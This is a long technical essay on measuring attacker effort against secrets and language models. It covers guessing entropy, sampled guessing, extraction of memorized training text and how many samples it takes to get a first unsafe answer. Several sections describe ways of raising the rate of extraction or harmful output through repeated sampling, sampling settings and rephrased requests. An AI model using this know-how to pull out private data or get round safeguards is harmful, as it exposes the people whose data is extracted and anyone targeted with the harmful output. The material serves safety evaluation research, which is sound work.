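An attacker may also want something other than the whole secret, such as the last four digits of a card number. Kurri, Managoli and Prabhakaran (2024), in *Maximal Guesswork Leakage*, account for every such goal. For each quantity that depends on the secret, including ones with added randomness, they divide the average number of guesses needed before the observation by the average needed after it, and take the logarithm. The largest result is the maximal guesswork leakage.

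They have an exact formula for one simple case. The secret is the result of a fair coin toss, and the attacker sees it except with probability p, when the attacker sees nothing. The leakage is then

log₂(2 / (1 + p))

If the attacker sees the coin half of the time, this gives 0.42 bits. Guessing the coin itself takes 1.5 guesses on average before the observation and 1.25 after it, a reduction of only 0.26 bits. The 0.42 figure is for whichever goal the observation helps most. Kurri and colleagues say that a formula for secrets in general appears difficult to find.

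The leakage from one particular observation is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any candidate's probability falls. This can be infinite even when the observation barely helps the attacker. If the attacker learns only that a PIN isn't 0000, the probability of 0000 falls to zero, which makes the leakage infinite, but the attacker saves only half a guess on average.

The infinity comes from goals that few attackers would have. Suppose a system gives every PIN the same label, except that 0000 gets one of a trillion random labels. Guessing the label takes about 50 million guesses on average before the observation and one after it. The saving grows without limit as the number of random labels increases.

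*Information Density Bounds for Privacy* (Saeidian, Grosse and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same formula gives the worst case whatever quantity the attacker wants to minimize, not just the number of guesses. This measure is useful for guaranteeing privacy against unknown attackers, but it is a poor estimate of how much a typical attacker gains.

### Why a random secret makes the comparison easy

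Exposure gives a definite number because the researchers create the canary themselves. They know the correct answer, and its fixed format limits the attacker to a known number of candidates. They also know exactly how well an attacker could do without the model, because they drew the canary at random and no word list, search engine or other model can do better than chance. In most uplift studies, by contrast, the result depends on which tools the researchers allow the attacker in the baseline.

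A password that somebody chose also has one correct answer, but an attacker without the model can do much better than chance. There are about 5.4 trillion strings of nine lower-case letters, so if a model ranked "liverpool" first among them, the password's exposure would be 42.3 bits. That would be the right figure if the attacker would otherwise have needed trillions of guesses. But Guesser A, the old word list from the first example, finds "liverpool" on its fifth guess, so the model saves an attacker who already has that list only four guesses.

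## What happens to these measures when guesses are sampled without a fixed list?

Guess numbers and guessing entropy assume that the attacker tries each candidate once, in a definite order. But people normally draw outputs from a language model at random, and draw again if one doesn't work. Outputs can repeat, they come in no particular order, and the sequence has no preset end. A secret therefore has no fixed guess number, because it may come up on the first try in one run and on the fiftieth in another. The average number of tries still exists in many cases, but it depends heavily on the outputs the model rarely produces.

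### How long one secret takes

Suppose the model produces the target with probability q each time and every draw starts afresh. The chance that the target first appears on draw k is

(1 − q)ᵏ⁻¹ × q

which is the chance of k − 1 misses followed by a hit. Statisticians call this a geometric distribution. Its average is 1/q, so a string with a probability of 0.015, like "bluebird" in the earlier example, takes about 67 draws on average.

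Individual attempts vary widely around that average. Half of them produce "bluebird" within 46 draws, but about one in twenty still hasn't after 200. Each wrong guess from a list brings the attacker closer to the right one, whereas after a wrong draw the expected wait is still 67 draws.

### The average over all secrets

To average over users, write p(y) for the probability that a user's secret is y and q(y) for the probability that the model produces y. The average number of draws is

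p(y₁)/q(y₁) + p(y₂)/q(y₂) + p(y₃)/q(y₃) + …

*Why Botnets Work* (Salamatian, Huleihel and colleagues, 2018) derives this sum for password attacks. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues, 2026) derives it again for language models and uses it to help judge when a model's answer to a math problem is likely to be wrong.

The table applies it to four secrets with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The third column gives the guess numbers for an attacker with a list in the best order. The last two columns give the average number of draws for an attacker who samples from p and for one who samples with the best possible probabilities.

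| Secret | Probability | Guess number | Draws, sampling from p | Draws, best sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 123456 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.71 |
| sunshine | 0.25 | 2 | 4 | 3.83 |
| dragon | 0.125 | 3 | 8 | 5.41 |
| bluebird | 0.125 | 4 | 8 | 5.41 |
| Average over users | | 1.875 | 4 | 3.66 |

When q equals p, every fraction in the sum is 1, so the average is the number of possible secrets, however unevenly people choose them. At the invented service with two popular secrets and a million rare ones, a model that had learned the users' habits perfectly would need 1,000,002 draws on average, compared with 125,002 guesses from an ordered list. Sampling all the secrets equally often would give the same average of 1,000,002, because the model needs fewer draws for popular secrets but more for rare ones, and these differences cancel exactly.

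The lowest average comes from sampling each secret in proportion to the square root of its probability. In the example, the best sampling probabilities are about 0.37, 0.26, 0.18 and 0.18. Rare secrets get more than their natural share of the draws because they are the ones that take longest. The average is then

(√p₁ + √p₂ + √p₃ + …)²

which comes to 3.66.

The number of guesses needed with an ordered list depends only on how the model ranks the candidates, but with sampling it also depends on the probabilities the model assigns. Suppose a model gives the four secrets probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01. It ranks them correctly, so an attacker working down its list still needs 1.875 guesses on average. An attacker who samples from the model needs 15.6 on average, and "bluebird", which has a probability of 0.01, accounts for 12.5 of those. If the model gave "bluebird" a probability of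 zero, the average would be infinite, even though seven in eight users have one of the other secrets.

### What the list is worth

A result that Arikan proved in 1996 limits how much an ordered list can save. Write S for the best sampled average and M for the number of possible secrets. Then

S / (1 + ln M) ≤ average guesses in order ≤ S

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the four secrets, this puts the ordered average between 1.54 and 3.66. For the invented service, S is about 251,000 and the lower limit about 17,000. Even with a trillion possible secrets, an attacker who samples at the best probabilities needs at most 29 times as many guesses as one with a perfect list. Salamatian and colleagues mention a later improvement that lowers the upper limit by a factor of two. In both examples here, the list roughly halves the average.

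Many of the extra draws are repeats, which an attacker can discard before trying them. Across the four secrets, sampling from p takes an average of 4 draws, of which only 2.19 are different guesses. At the invented service, the million draws contain about 125,000 different guesses, almost exactly as many as an ordered list needs, so a login page would count nearly the same number of failed attempts. But the attacker would have to generate eight times as many outputs and keep a record of those already tried. A guess budget for a sampled model is therefore ambiguous unless the researcher says whether repeats count. Anand and colleagues and *MAYA* differ on this point.

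Information theorists studied sampled guessing before language models became common, because the computers in a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) may be unable to coordinate a shared list. Salamatian and colleagues proved that if these computers guess at random with suitable probabilities, the average number of guesses grows with the length of the secret at the same exponential rate as with an ordered list. Arikan's result helps explain this, since M grows exponentially with length but ln M grows only in proportion to it. Merhav and Cohen (2018), in *Universal Randomized Guessing with Application to Asynchronous Decentralized Brute-Force Attacks*, reached the same rate for attackers who also don't know how likely each secret is.

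These theorems are of little use for ordinary passwords because they concern very long secrets, and Merhav and Cohen acknowledge that the secrets people make up are relatively short. Two quantities that grow at the same rate can also differ by a large factor. For ten-character passwords drawn from 95 characters, Arikan's factor could be as high as 47.

### A limited number of draws

With a budget of J draws, the share of accounts the attacker opens is

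p(y₁) × (1 − (1 − q(y₁))ᴶ) + p(y₂) × (1 − (1 − q(y₂))ᴶ) + …

This is the counterpart of the β-success-rate, and a secret the model can't produce just adds zero. At the invented service, the formula gives these results:

| Way of guessing | 2 guesses | 10 guesses | 100 guesses | Average needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordered list | 75% | 75% | 75% | 125,002 |
| Sampling from p | 48% | 74% | 75% | 1,000,002 |
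| Sampling for the lowest average | 0.2% | 0.9% | 9% | 251,209 |

Sampling from p has by far the worst average, but with ten draws it does nearly as well as the list. The sampling probabilities with the lowest average would be useless to an attacker at a login page, because 99.8% of the draws are rare strings.

No single set of sampling probabilities is best for every guess budget and for the average number of guesses, as an ordered list is. Salamatian and colleagues found this in real data too, using the 10,000 most common passwords from part of a leak at the software company Adobe. Sampling these passwords in proportion to their popularity took about 10,000 guesses on average, as the formula predicts. The probabilities that minimize the average reduced it to about 6,600, but they found fewer passwords than sampling by popularity when the number of guesses was small.

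### Tries needed for a chosen chance of success

An infinite or enormous average does little to show whether a model will reveal a particular secret. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) instead calculate how many tries give a chosen chance of success. They give the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and check whether it writes the continuation word for word. They call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent tries produce the continuation at least once with probability p or more. Here p is the chosen chance of success, not how often people choose a secret.

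If one try succeeds with probability q, then n tries all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The number of tries must therefore satisfy

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's model Llama 1 30B, given the start of a famous sentence from *The Great Gatsby*, completes it exactly 35.2% of the time. An exact completion therefore takes 2.84 tries on average. For a 95% chance of at least one exact completion, the formula gives log 0.05 / log 0.648 = 6.9, so seven tries are enough.

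| Chance per try | Average tries | Tries for 50% | Tries for 95% | Tries for 99.9% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35.2% | 2.84 | 2 | 7 | 16 |
| 16.2% | 6.2 | 4 | 17 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 6,905 |

The 16.2% is from a passage that Hayes and colleagues tested on the model Pythia 12B. The 0.1% is the lowest chance that Cooper and colleagues count as successful extraction in their main experiments, which cover 200 books. They add that the practical risk may be limited if a passage takes thousands of prompts to reproduce.

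Researchers can compute these figures by feeding the model the whole passage once and multiplying the token probabilities, instead of running it thousands of times. Hayes and colleagues checked this shortcut on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 outputs for each, and the observed frequencies matched the formula.

Earlier tests of memorization usually took the model's most probable token at every step and recorded a single yes or no. Hayes and colleagues show that this can be misleading. In the Pythia 12B example, the most probable token was correct for the first 36 steps of the continuation. The next correct token was only the second most probable, so the output went wrong there and stayed wrong. A user who sampled instead would get the whole continuation after about six tries.

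They also compared the two methods on 10,000 passages from the Enron emails. The yes-or-no test extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B, while the sampling measure reached 9.04% with enough tries. Sampling needed more than 17 tries to match the 1.3% at a 50% chance of success, and more than 169 at 99.9%.

The choice of test can change which model looks riskier. Pythia 1B revealed more passages than the similar-sized GPT-Neo 1.3B when both always took the most probable token. With sampling, GPT-Neo revealed more at every number of tries and every chance of success that Hayes and colleagues compared.

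The same test on emails the model had not been trained on shows how often a match might occur without memorization. With a required chance of 90%, 500,000 tries extracted only 0.3% of these emails, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. This is strong evidence that most of the matches with training emails came from memorization, although the two sets may differ in how predictable they are.

This measure has the same limitation as a guessing curve when used to compare attackers, because somebody has to choose n or p. Hayes and colleagues deliberately recommend no values, since a risk that is tolerable for a common phrase may be intolerable for a phone number. Suppose a model produces "liverpool" in 35.2% of samples, while guesser A, the word list from the first example, always reaches it on the fifth guess. The model is more likely to succeed within four guesses (82% against 0%), but the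 list is more likely to succeed within five (100% against 89%).

### Secrets the model can never produce

Most programs that sample from language models drop unlikely tokens before each draw. A common setting, top-k, keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. This shrinks the model's support, the set of outputs it can produce. PassGPT+ samples this way, and every password it generates starts with a letter, a digit or one of five symbols, so no number of samples will produce a password that begins with a dollar sign.

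If the model can never generate one of the possible secrets, the average number of draws is infinite. Leaving such secrets out of the average is worse, because the model then gets a better score when it can't guess a secret. If the program in the four-secret example stopped generating "bluebird" and rescaled the other probabilities, the average for the secrets it can still find would fall from 4 draws to 3.

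The published remedy is to report the share of secrets found within a given number of tries, as Hayes and colleagues do. For a restricted model, the curve levels off at a ceiling, such as the 9.04% they measured for Pythia 2.8B using top-k sampling with k set to 40. Top-k would explain a ceiling like this, because the model can't produce a continuation if even one of its tokens is excluded. Without such exclusions, every continuation would eventually appear.

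The ceiling depends on the sampling settings as well as the model, so an attacker who can change k can change the ceiling. If the provider hides the probabilities, an outsider can't easily distinguish an impossible output from a rare one. After a thousand failed tries, the output could still be possible, though its chance per try is probably below 0.3%.

### One string, several token sequences

A model can often produce the same string from more than one sequence of tokens. It might produce "bluebird" as "blue" and "bird", or as "blueb" and "ird". If the first sequence has a probability of 0.015 and the second 0.005, the string has a probability of 0.02 and takes 50 draws on average, instead of the 67 calculated from the first sequence alone. Researchers usually count only the sequence that the model's own tokenizer would use, so they overestimate the number of draws.

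Adding up all the routes is impractical for long strings because the number of routes grows exponentially with length. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing the exact total is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula, a problem with no known fast general method.

In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) estimated the total probability of a text by sampling different tokenizations of it and weighting them, much as the Monte Carlo estimator weights sampled passwords. In most cases, including tokenizations other than the default changed the logarithm of the probability by no more than 0.5%. For a password with a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, a 0.5% change is 0.2 bits, or about 13% fewer draws, which hardly matters when guess numbers differ by factors of thousands.

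But the gap was larger for text with long, complex words. Many passwords resemble such words more than ordinary sentences, so the 0.5% figure may be too low for them. A researcher can avoid the calculation by sampling and comparing the finished strings, which includes every way the model can produce a string. This works only for strings likely enough to appear in the sample.

Anand and colleagues prevent most of the problem by training PassGPT+ to write one token per character. GPT-2's standard tokenizer might split "monkey123" into "mon", "key" and "123", or into "monkey", "12" and "3". With one token per character, there is a single standard way to split the password. This requires retraining, so it doesn't help someone who wants to measure a general-purpose model as it is.

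### Prompts, temperature and other settings

Changing the temperature changes every probability in the sum. Suppose each of the four secrets is a single token and the model's probabilities equal p at temperature 1:

| Way of guessing | Success with one guess | Average needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordered list | 50% | 1.875 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 42% | 7.56 |
| Temperature 1 | 34% | 4 |
| Temperature 2 | 30% | 3.66 |

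A low temperature helps an attacker who has only one guess but hurts one who keeps guessing until they succeed. For the second attacker, temperature 2 gives the lowest possible average number of guesses because it has the same effect as taking the square root of each probability.

For longer strings, applying a temperature to each token generally doesn't have the same effect as applying it to the probability of the whole string. Power sampling methods reduce this difference by generating many candidate outputs in parallel and reweighting them as they grow. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues use such a method, but only to favor outputs that were already likely. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities and more computation per answer.

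The prompt has a similar effect, which can't be fully corrected. Hayes and colleagues calculate the chance of success for one fixed prompt, usually the 50 tokens that precede the target in the training data. An attacker may not have that text, or may have a better prompt. Hayes and colleagues describe the attacker in their tests as relatively benign, with ordinary access and limited additional information. Changing the instruction alone quadrupled PassLLM's success on RockYou passwords, so needing many tries with one prompt doesn't show that a secret is safe. Cooper and colleagues always state the model and sampling settings next to a probability, which makes the figures repeatable, but figures with different settings still aren't comparable.

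Diffusion language models, a newer type, start with a row of blanks and fill in several at a time instead of writing from left to right. The order can vary between attempts. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) extend the measure of Hayes and colleagues to these models. A single pass no longer gives a reliable estimate of the chance of success, so they average over several attempts.

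The result also depends on how many steps the model takes to fill the blanks. In one example, LLaDA-8B reproduced an email address exactly when it used the maximum number of steps but got it wrong when it filled all the blanks in one step. Luo and colleagues prove that, if the order of filling is fixed and more correct context never makes the remaining tokens harder to recover, splitting the work into smaller steps can't lower the chance of an exact match. A tester who uses few steps to save time may therefore underestimate how much an attacker could extract.

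### Whether the model's probabilities give a good order

Instead of sampling, an attacker who can see the model's probabilities could work down a ranked list, as is assumed in the exposure metric. That helps only if the model ranks likely secrets above unlikely ones.

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) argues that the probabilities of a modern language model are not sound estimates of how likely things are in the world. In the first stage of training, the model learns how often people write something, which can differ from how often it is true. The paper cites research in which language models tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

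Later training rewards the model for giving good answers, which changes the probabilities again. If a coin lands on heads 60% of the time, the best prediction for every toss is heads, so a model trained to predict correctly should give heads a probability of 100%, even though that is a wrong estimate of how often the coin lands on heads. A model that treated passwords the same way would always answer "123456" in the four-secret example. Its first guess would succeed half the time, and repeating it would never open the remaining accounts.

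This criticism is more serious for a general chat model than for models like PassGPT, which learn directly from leaked passwords how often people choose each one. The password that Claude kept repeating in Irregular's test may show what the model treats as a good password, but not what people choose.

Wagner and Abend recommend prompting the model to include probabilities in its answer. It can then output a 60% chance of heads while still predicting heads. They note that someone must separately check whether the stated numbers obey the rules of probability. The approach might help with a short list of candidates, but no one could request a separate estimate for each of a trillion passwords.

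A formula also gives the penalty for relying on wrong probabilities. Kumar, Sunny and colleagues (2020) show in *Are Guessing, Source Coding, and Tasks Partitioning Birds of a Feather?* that the same penalty applies to sampled guessing and, for long secrets, to guessing in order. The penalty is zero only when the assumed probabilities are exactly right. An attacker who assumes the probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01 from the earlier example, and chooses the best sampling probabilities for them, needs 4.77 draws on average instead of 3.66, a penalty of about 0.4 bits.

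Calculating the penalty requires the true probability of every secret. For passwords, even Bonneau's sample of 69 million users was too small to determine how common the rare ones are. Researchers can still test the order of a model's guesses on leaked passwords, as they do when they plot a guessing curve, but they can only do this for kinds of secret they have a large collection of.

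## What happens when many different outputs would count as success?

A login page accepts one string for each account, but a test program may accept thousands of different pieces of code that do the same job, and a scammer can use any email that persuades the recipient. When many outputs would succeed, the position of any one of them in a list of guesses is a poor guide to the attacker's work. The number of attempts until the first success still measures that work, but someone has to decide what counts as success.

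Suppose a model can write 91,000 different programs. Of these, 90,000 don't work, each with a probability of 0.000011, and 1,000 do, each with a probability of 0.00001. An attacker who works down the list from most to least probable tries all 90,000 failures first. An attacker who samples from the model gets a working program in 1% of draws, so the first success takes 100 draws on average. With passwords, by contrast, a list in the best order always needs fewer guesses on average than sampling.

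Sorting the list by the model's probabilities works badly here because they reflect how often the model writes a program, not how likely the program is to work. Sorting by the chance of working would be better for the attacker, but anyone who could do that reliably would need only one attempt.

The guess number of a single working program would be just as misleading. It takes 100,000 draws on average to get a particular working program, a thousand times as many as it takes to get any program that works.

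The chance that one attempt succeeds, s, is the total probability of all the outputs the checker would accept. If attempts are independent, the number needed for the first success follows the geometric distribution from the previous section, with an average of 1/s. Researchers can estimate s without listing every acceptable output by sampling from the model and measuring the fraction of samples the checker accepts.

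### Guessing within an allowed error

*Guessing Subject to Distortion* (Arikan and Merhav, 1998) extended the theory of guessing to answers that only have to be close. Bob draws a secret, and Alice offers guesses in a fixed order until one is within a set distance of the secret. If the allowed distance is zero, this is ordinary password guessing.

Suppose a worn combination lock opens when the dial is at most one number away from the right one. The right number is 1 for 40% of locks, 2 for 20% and 3 for 40%. An attacker who starts with 1 or 3, the most likely numbers, needs 1.4 guesses on average, but one who starts with 2, the least likely, opens every lock on the first guess. Trying candidates from most to least probable is no longer the best strategy, because a good guess is now one that is close to many likely secrets.

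For long secrets made of N independent symbols, Arikan and Merhav calculated how fast the best possible average grows. It grows roughly as e^(N × E), where

E = the largest value of R(Q) − K(Q, P) over all Q

P is the true probabilities of the symbols, and Q is the symbol frequencies in a particular secret. R(Q) is the least information per symbol needed to describe such a secret within the allowed error, and K(Q, P) measures how unusual those frequencies are. For random bits, allowing 10% of them to be wrong reduces the growth from 2^N to about 2^(0.53 × N).

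This average has the same weakness as guessing entropy. Suppose a secret has 1,000 symbols, each with a 10% chance of being 1 and otherwise 0, and a guess succeeds if it is wrong in at most 15% of positions. Guessing all 0s succeeds more than 99.999% of the time. Yet the formula puts the average on the order of 10²⁰ guesses, because the rare secrets with far more 1s than usual take an enormous number of guesses. Arikan and Merhav point out that such atypical secrets dominate the average.

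The later paper *Universal Randomized Guessing Subjected to Distortion* (2021) also covers sampling. It is about finding a strategy that several guessers can use at once without remembering earlier guesses, and that still performs optimally for very long secrets.

*Soft Guessing Under Logarithmic Loss Allowing Errors and Variable-Length Source Coding* (Saito and Joudeh, 2025) studies guesses that are probability distributions over the possible secrets. A guess succeeds if it gives the real secret a probability of at least 2^(−D), where D is the allowed error. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so one guess can cover at most 2^D secrets. If D is 3, each guess can cover eight secrets, and 1,250 guesses are enough for any four-digit PIN. The paper also lets the guesser give up but limits how often, because a guesser could otherwise reduce the average number of guesses by giving up early.

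All of these results require a measure of the distance between a guess and the secret, and a threshold for success. Both are easy to choose for a dial or a string of bits, but a suitable distance is hard to think of for scam emails. Two emails may differ only in the name of a bank, and the recipient may be fooled only by the one that names their own bank.

### Gain functions

*Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) defines success more flexibly, using a gain function that specifies how much the attacker benefits from each guess for each possible secret. The function can reward a guess that is close to the secret, gets part of it right or identifies one of its properties. It can also allow several tries.

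*An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (2018) describes how to measure leakage with such a function. The attacker chooses the guess with the highest expected gain, first without any observation about the secret and then with one. The leakage is the ratio of the two expected gains or the difference between them. With suitable gain functions, the framework also covers Shannon entropy, guessing entropy and min-entropy.

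Take the four secrets from earlier, "123456", "sunshine", "dragon" and "bluebird", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Suppose the attacker learns whether a user's password consists of digits:

| Attacker's goal | Success without the clue | Success with the clue | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find the password in one guess | 50% | 75% | 1.5 |
| Find the password in two guesses | 75% | 87.5% | 1.17 |
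| Know whether it consists of digits | 50% | 100% | 2 |

This resembles an uplift measurement because the two attackers differ only in the clue. The result depends on the goal, even though the secrets and the clue stay the same.

A gain can be a fraction, so it could represent a message that persuades 3% of its recipients. But the calculation requires the gain for every combination of guess and secret, and the probability of every secret. For a scam email, the researcher would have to know how well each possible text works on each kind of recipient, and an attacker who knew that would have little need to guess.

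### Near matches to a known text

Memorized text is an easier case. There is one correct passage, but a copy with a few changed words may be almost as harmful. Hayes and colleagues defined a version of their extraction measure that accepts such copies, but noted that computing it directly can take a lot of computation.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes less computation. In one example, Llama 1 13B reproduces a passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly 14.3% of the time. It produces two slightly different versions 14.8% and 6.7% of the time. An attacker who would accept any of the three succeeds at least 35.8% of the time and needs fewer than three tries on average, instead of the seven needed to get the exact passage.

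Adding up the probabilities of all the near matches is impossible in practice, because a passage of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has more than a trillion variants with at most two substituted tokens. Sampling the model's outputs avoids listing every variant, but reliably estimating a probability of 0.1% takes about 100,000 samples per passage.

Cooper and colleagues instead build continuations one token at a time and keep only the most probable partial ones, typically 20, at each step. They then add up the probabilities of the finished continuations that are close enough to the original. The sum is a guaranteed lower limit on the probability of a near match, and it takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. For one passage with a near-match probability of roughly 1%, the limit was 89.4% of the estimate from 10,000 samples, whereas 20 samples contained no match.

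When near matches also counted as success, the share of Wikipedia passages classed as extractable from OLMo 2 32B rose from 1.42% to 2.57%. For some passages, the chance of success per try rose from zero to over 85%.

These figures depend on the choice of distance and tolerance. Suppose a model leaves out the first token of a passage and gets everything else right. Hamming distance compares the two texts position by position, so it may count nearly every token as wrong. Levenshtein distance allows insertions and deletions, so it counts only two changes. The tolerance must also suit the secret, since a card number with one wrong digit doesn't work, while a novel with one wrong word is still readable.

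### Attempts until the first unsafe answer

Most harmful outputs have no original text to compare them with. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) uses an automatic checker instead. It defines time-to-unsafe-sampling as the number of answers a model generates for a prompt, up to and including the first unsafe one.

Many tests end before anything unsafe appears, which makes it hard to estimate the average number of answers needed to get an unsafe one. Suppose researchers generate up to ten answers for each of three prompts. The first unsafe answer is the third for one prompt and the eighth for another, and the last prompt produces none. Leaving out the last prompt gives an average of 5.5 answers, and counting it as 10 gives an average of 7. Both averages are far too low if that prompt would have taken a million answers.

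Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive, because they know only that those patients survived at least that long. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that handles such incomplete observations, and Davidov and colleagues apply it to prompts. They calculate a lower limit for each new prompt, rather than an average, so that about 90% of prompts produce their first unsafe answer no earlier than the limit.

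Davidov and colleagues first train a model to predict from a prompt's text how many answers it will take to get an unsafe one. They then test the predictions on separate prompts. They can't run long tests on all of them, so a program selects some at random and generates answers up to a predicted number. Because each prompt's chance of selection is known, the program can correct for the ones it skipped. Finally, they adjust the predictions until unsafe answers come earlier than predicted for at most about 10% of prompts.

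The experiment used 99,442 sentence beginnings as prompts and about 30 million answers from Llama 3.2 1B. The limits held for close to 90% of the test prompts, as intended. Because people couldn't label millions of answers, a toxic-language classifier determined which were unsafe. The limits therefore predict when the classifier will first flag an answer, which is not necessarily when the model first gives an unsafe one.

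The 90% guarantee applies to all prompts together, so fewer than 90% of the limits might hold among the prompts with the highest limits. The guarantee also requires new prompts to come from the same population as the tested ones, and an attacker who searches for weak prompts would violate that condition.

### Ten thousand answers to the same request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference many attempts make. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, without any special wording to get around the models' safeguards. For each request, they took the answer a model gives when it always chooses the most probable token, then sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

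| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of requests rose from about 5 to about 230. A developer who tested one answer per request would have missed almost all of this risk.

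The ranking of the models can also change with the number of samples. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it gave harmful answers to more. The two curves cross, like those of guessers A and B.

Angell and colleagues are concerned with models that receive enormous numbers of requests in total, though few people would ask the same question 10,000 times. If a model receives a million requests a day, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the model gives one harmful answer a day on average.

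Small changes in wording can matter more than the number of attempts. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase the requests without changing their meaning, and the chance of a harmful answer often shifted by several orders of magnitude. In one case it rose from about one in eight million to 28%, which would cut the average number of attempts an attacker needs from about eight million to about four. The 74% therefore applies to one set of wordings, and an attacker who varied them might need far fewer attempts.

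### When the checker makes mistakes

A login page almost never accepts a wrong password, so password researchers can ignore false successes. Automatic judges sometimes label a harmless answer harmful, and these errors matter more as the number of attempts grows. If a judge makes this mistake on one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never gives a harmful answer has a 1% chance of at least one false success after 100 answers and a 63% chance after 10,000.

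Mistakes of this kind could have inflated the results of Angell and colleagues, who acknowledge that such judges are fallible. In the table, Olmo-3-7B reached only 17.9%. If the judge were equally likely to err on every answer, it could have wrongly flagged at most about one harmless answer in 50,000, which would explain at most about 18 percentage points of Llama-3.1-8B's 74%. But this isn't a firm limit, because the judge may make more mistakes with one model's style of answering than with another's.

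*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automatic judges with human labels on 6,442 answers to adversarial prompts, and finds the judges only slightly better than a coin flip on average. Such prompts can produce distorted text unlike the harmful answers that the judges learned to recognize. False alarms especially inflated the reported success of popular attacks that make many attempts. Angell and colleagues used plain requests, which may make the judge's task easier.

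False successes also make up a larger share of the total when real ones are rare. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models to solve math problems, gives the formula. If a is the share of attempts that really succeed, e is the share of failures that the checker accepts, and the checker accepts every real success, then the false share of accepted outputs is

(1 − a) × e / (a + (1 − a) × e)

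If e is 1% and half of all attempts succeed, about 1% of accepted outputs are false. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, 99% of accepted outputs are false. A judge that is adequate for a model that often gives harmful answers can therefore be nearly useless for one that rarely does.

Rechecking an accepted answer may help. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the majority verdict of N independent checks of the same answer is wrong with a probability of at most e^(−N/18). By this bound, 83 checks are enough to reduce the error to 1%. The theorem requires right answers to pass clearly more often than wrong ones, which may not be true with a learned judge. It also doesn't apply to sampling new answers until one passes, since each new answer is another chance for a false success.

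Without that gap, more checking can lower the share of accepted answers that are right. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), 40% of the answers are right. Of these, 90% always pass the check and the rest never do. Of the wrong answers, 60% are convincing and pass a check 75% of the time, while the others pass 5% of the time. After a single check, 56% of the accepted answers are right. After a majority vote over very many checks, only 50% are, because the convincing wrong answers now pass every time.

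### Why a harmful answer is not yet uplift

Even a perfect judge of harmful answers wouldn't measure uplift. Angell and colleagues score only what the models write. They don't test whether an attacker can use the answers, or compare that attacker with one who has other tools.

Suppose a scammer's own emails deceive 2% of recipients, and a model's emails also deceive 2%. A judge might correctly mark all of the model's emails as harmful, even though they don't raise the scammer's success rate. The model might still save the scammer time, but a researcher would have to measure that separately. For other requests, an attacker may find the same information with a search engine in less time than it takes to generate thousands of answers.

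The attacker also needs a way to recognize a useful answer. Hayes and colleagues note that an attacker can often verify a card number or phone number by other means, so a success after many attempts is as useful as one on the first. Someone who wants technical instructions but doesn't know enough to check them may be unable to find the one correct version among 10,000. The researchers use a judge to identify correct answers, and a real attacker may have no equivalent.

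### Attempts that build on earlier ones

All the calculations with 1/s assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. That assumption doesn't fit an AI agent, which works through a task in steps and sees the result of each. If its program fails a test, the error message may identify the faulty line, and the agent can correct it in the next version.

Suppose a lock with a four-digit PIN showed which digits were right after each attempt. An attacker could try 0000, 1111 and so on up to 8888, and would then know the whole PIN, so ten attempts would always be enough. A lock that shows only whether the whole PIN is right can take 10,000 attempts. Arikan and Merhav noted that their model covers only searches in a fixed order, while in practical searches the searcher often learns exactly how far off each guess was.

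Learning from earlier attempts usually helps, but an agent may also misread a task and keep building on the same mistake, which can make repeated attempts less useful than they seem. If an agent succeeds on 10% of first attempts, ten independent attempts would give it a 65% chance of at least one success. But if half the runs always fail because the agent never corrects an initial mistake, and each attempt in the other half has a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is only 45%, even though the first attempt still succeeds 10% of the time.

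The time to the first success remains meaningful in either case. Davidov and colleagues prove that their guarantee holds for any dependence between attempts on the same prompt, as long as the prompts themselves are independent. When attempts depend on each other, a researcher must observe them in sequence, because the success rate from separate single attempts no longer determines the time to the first success. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions and answers, but they suggest that a simulated user could extend their method to longer conversations. The result would then also depend on how realistic the simulated user's responses are.

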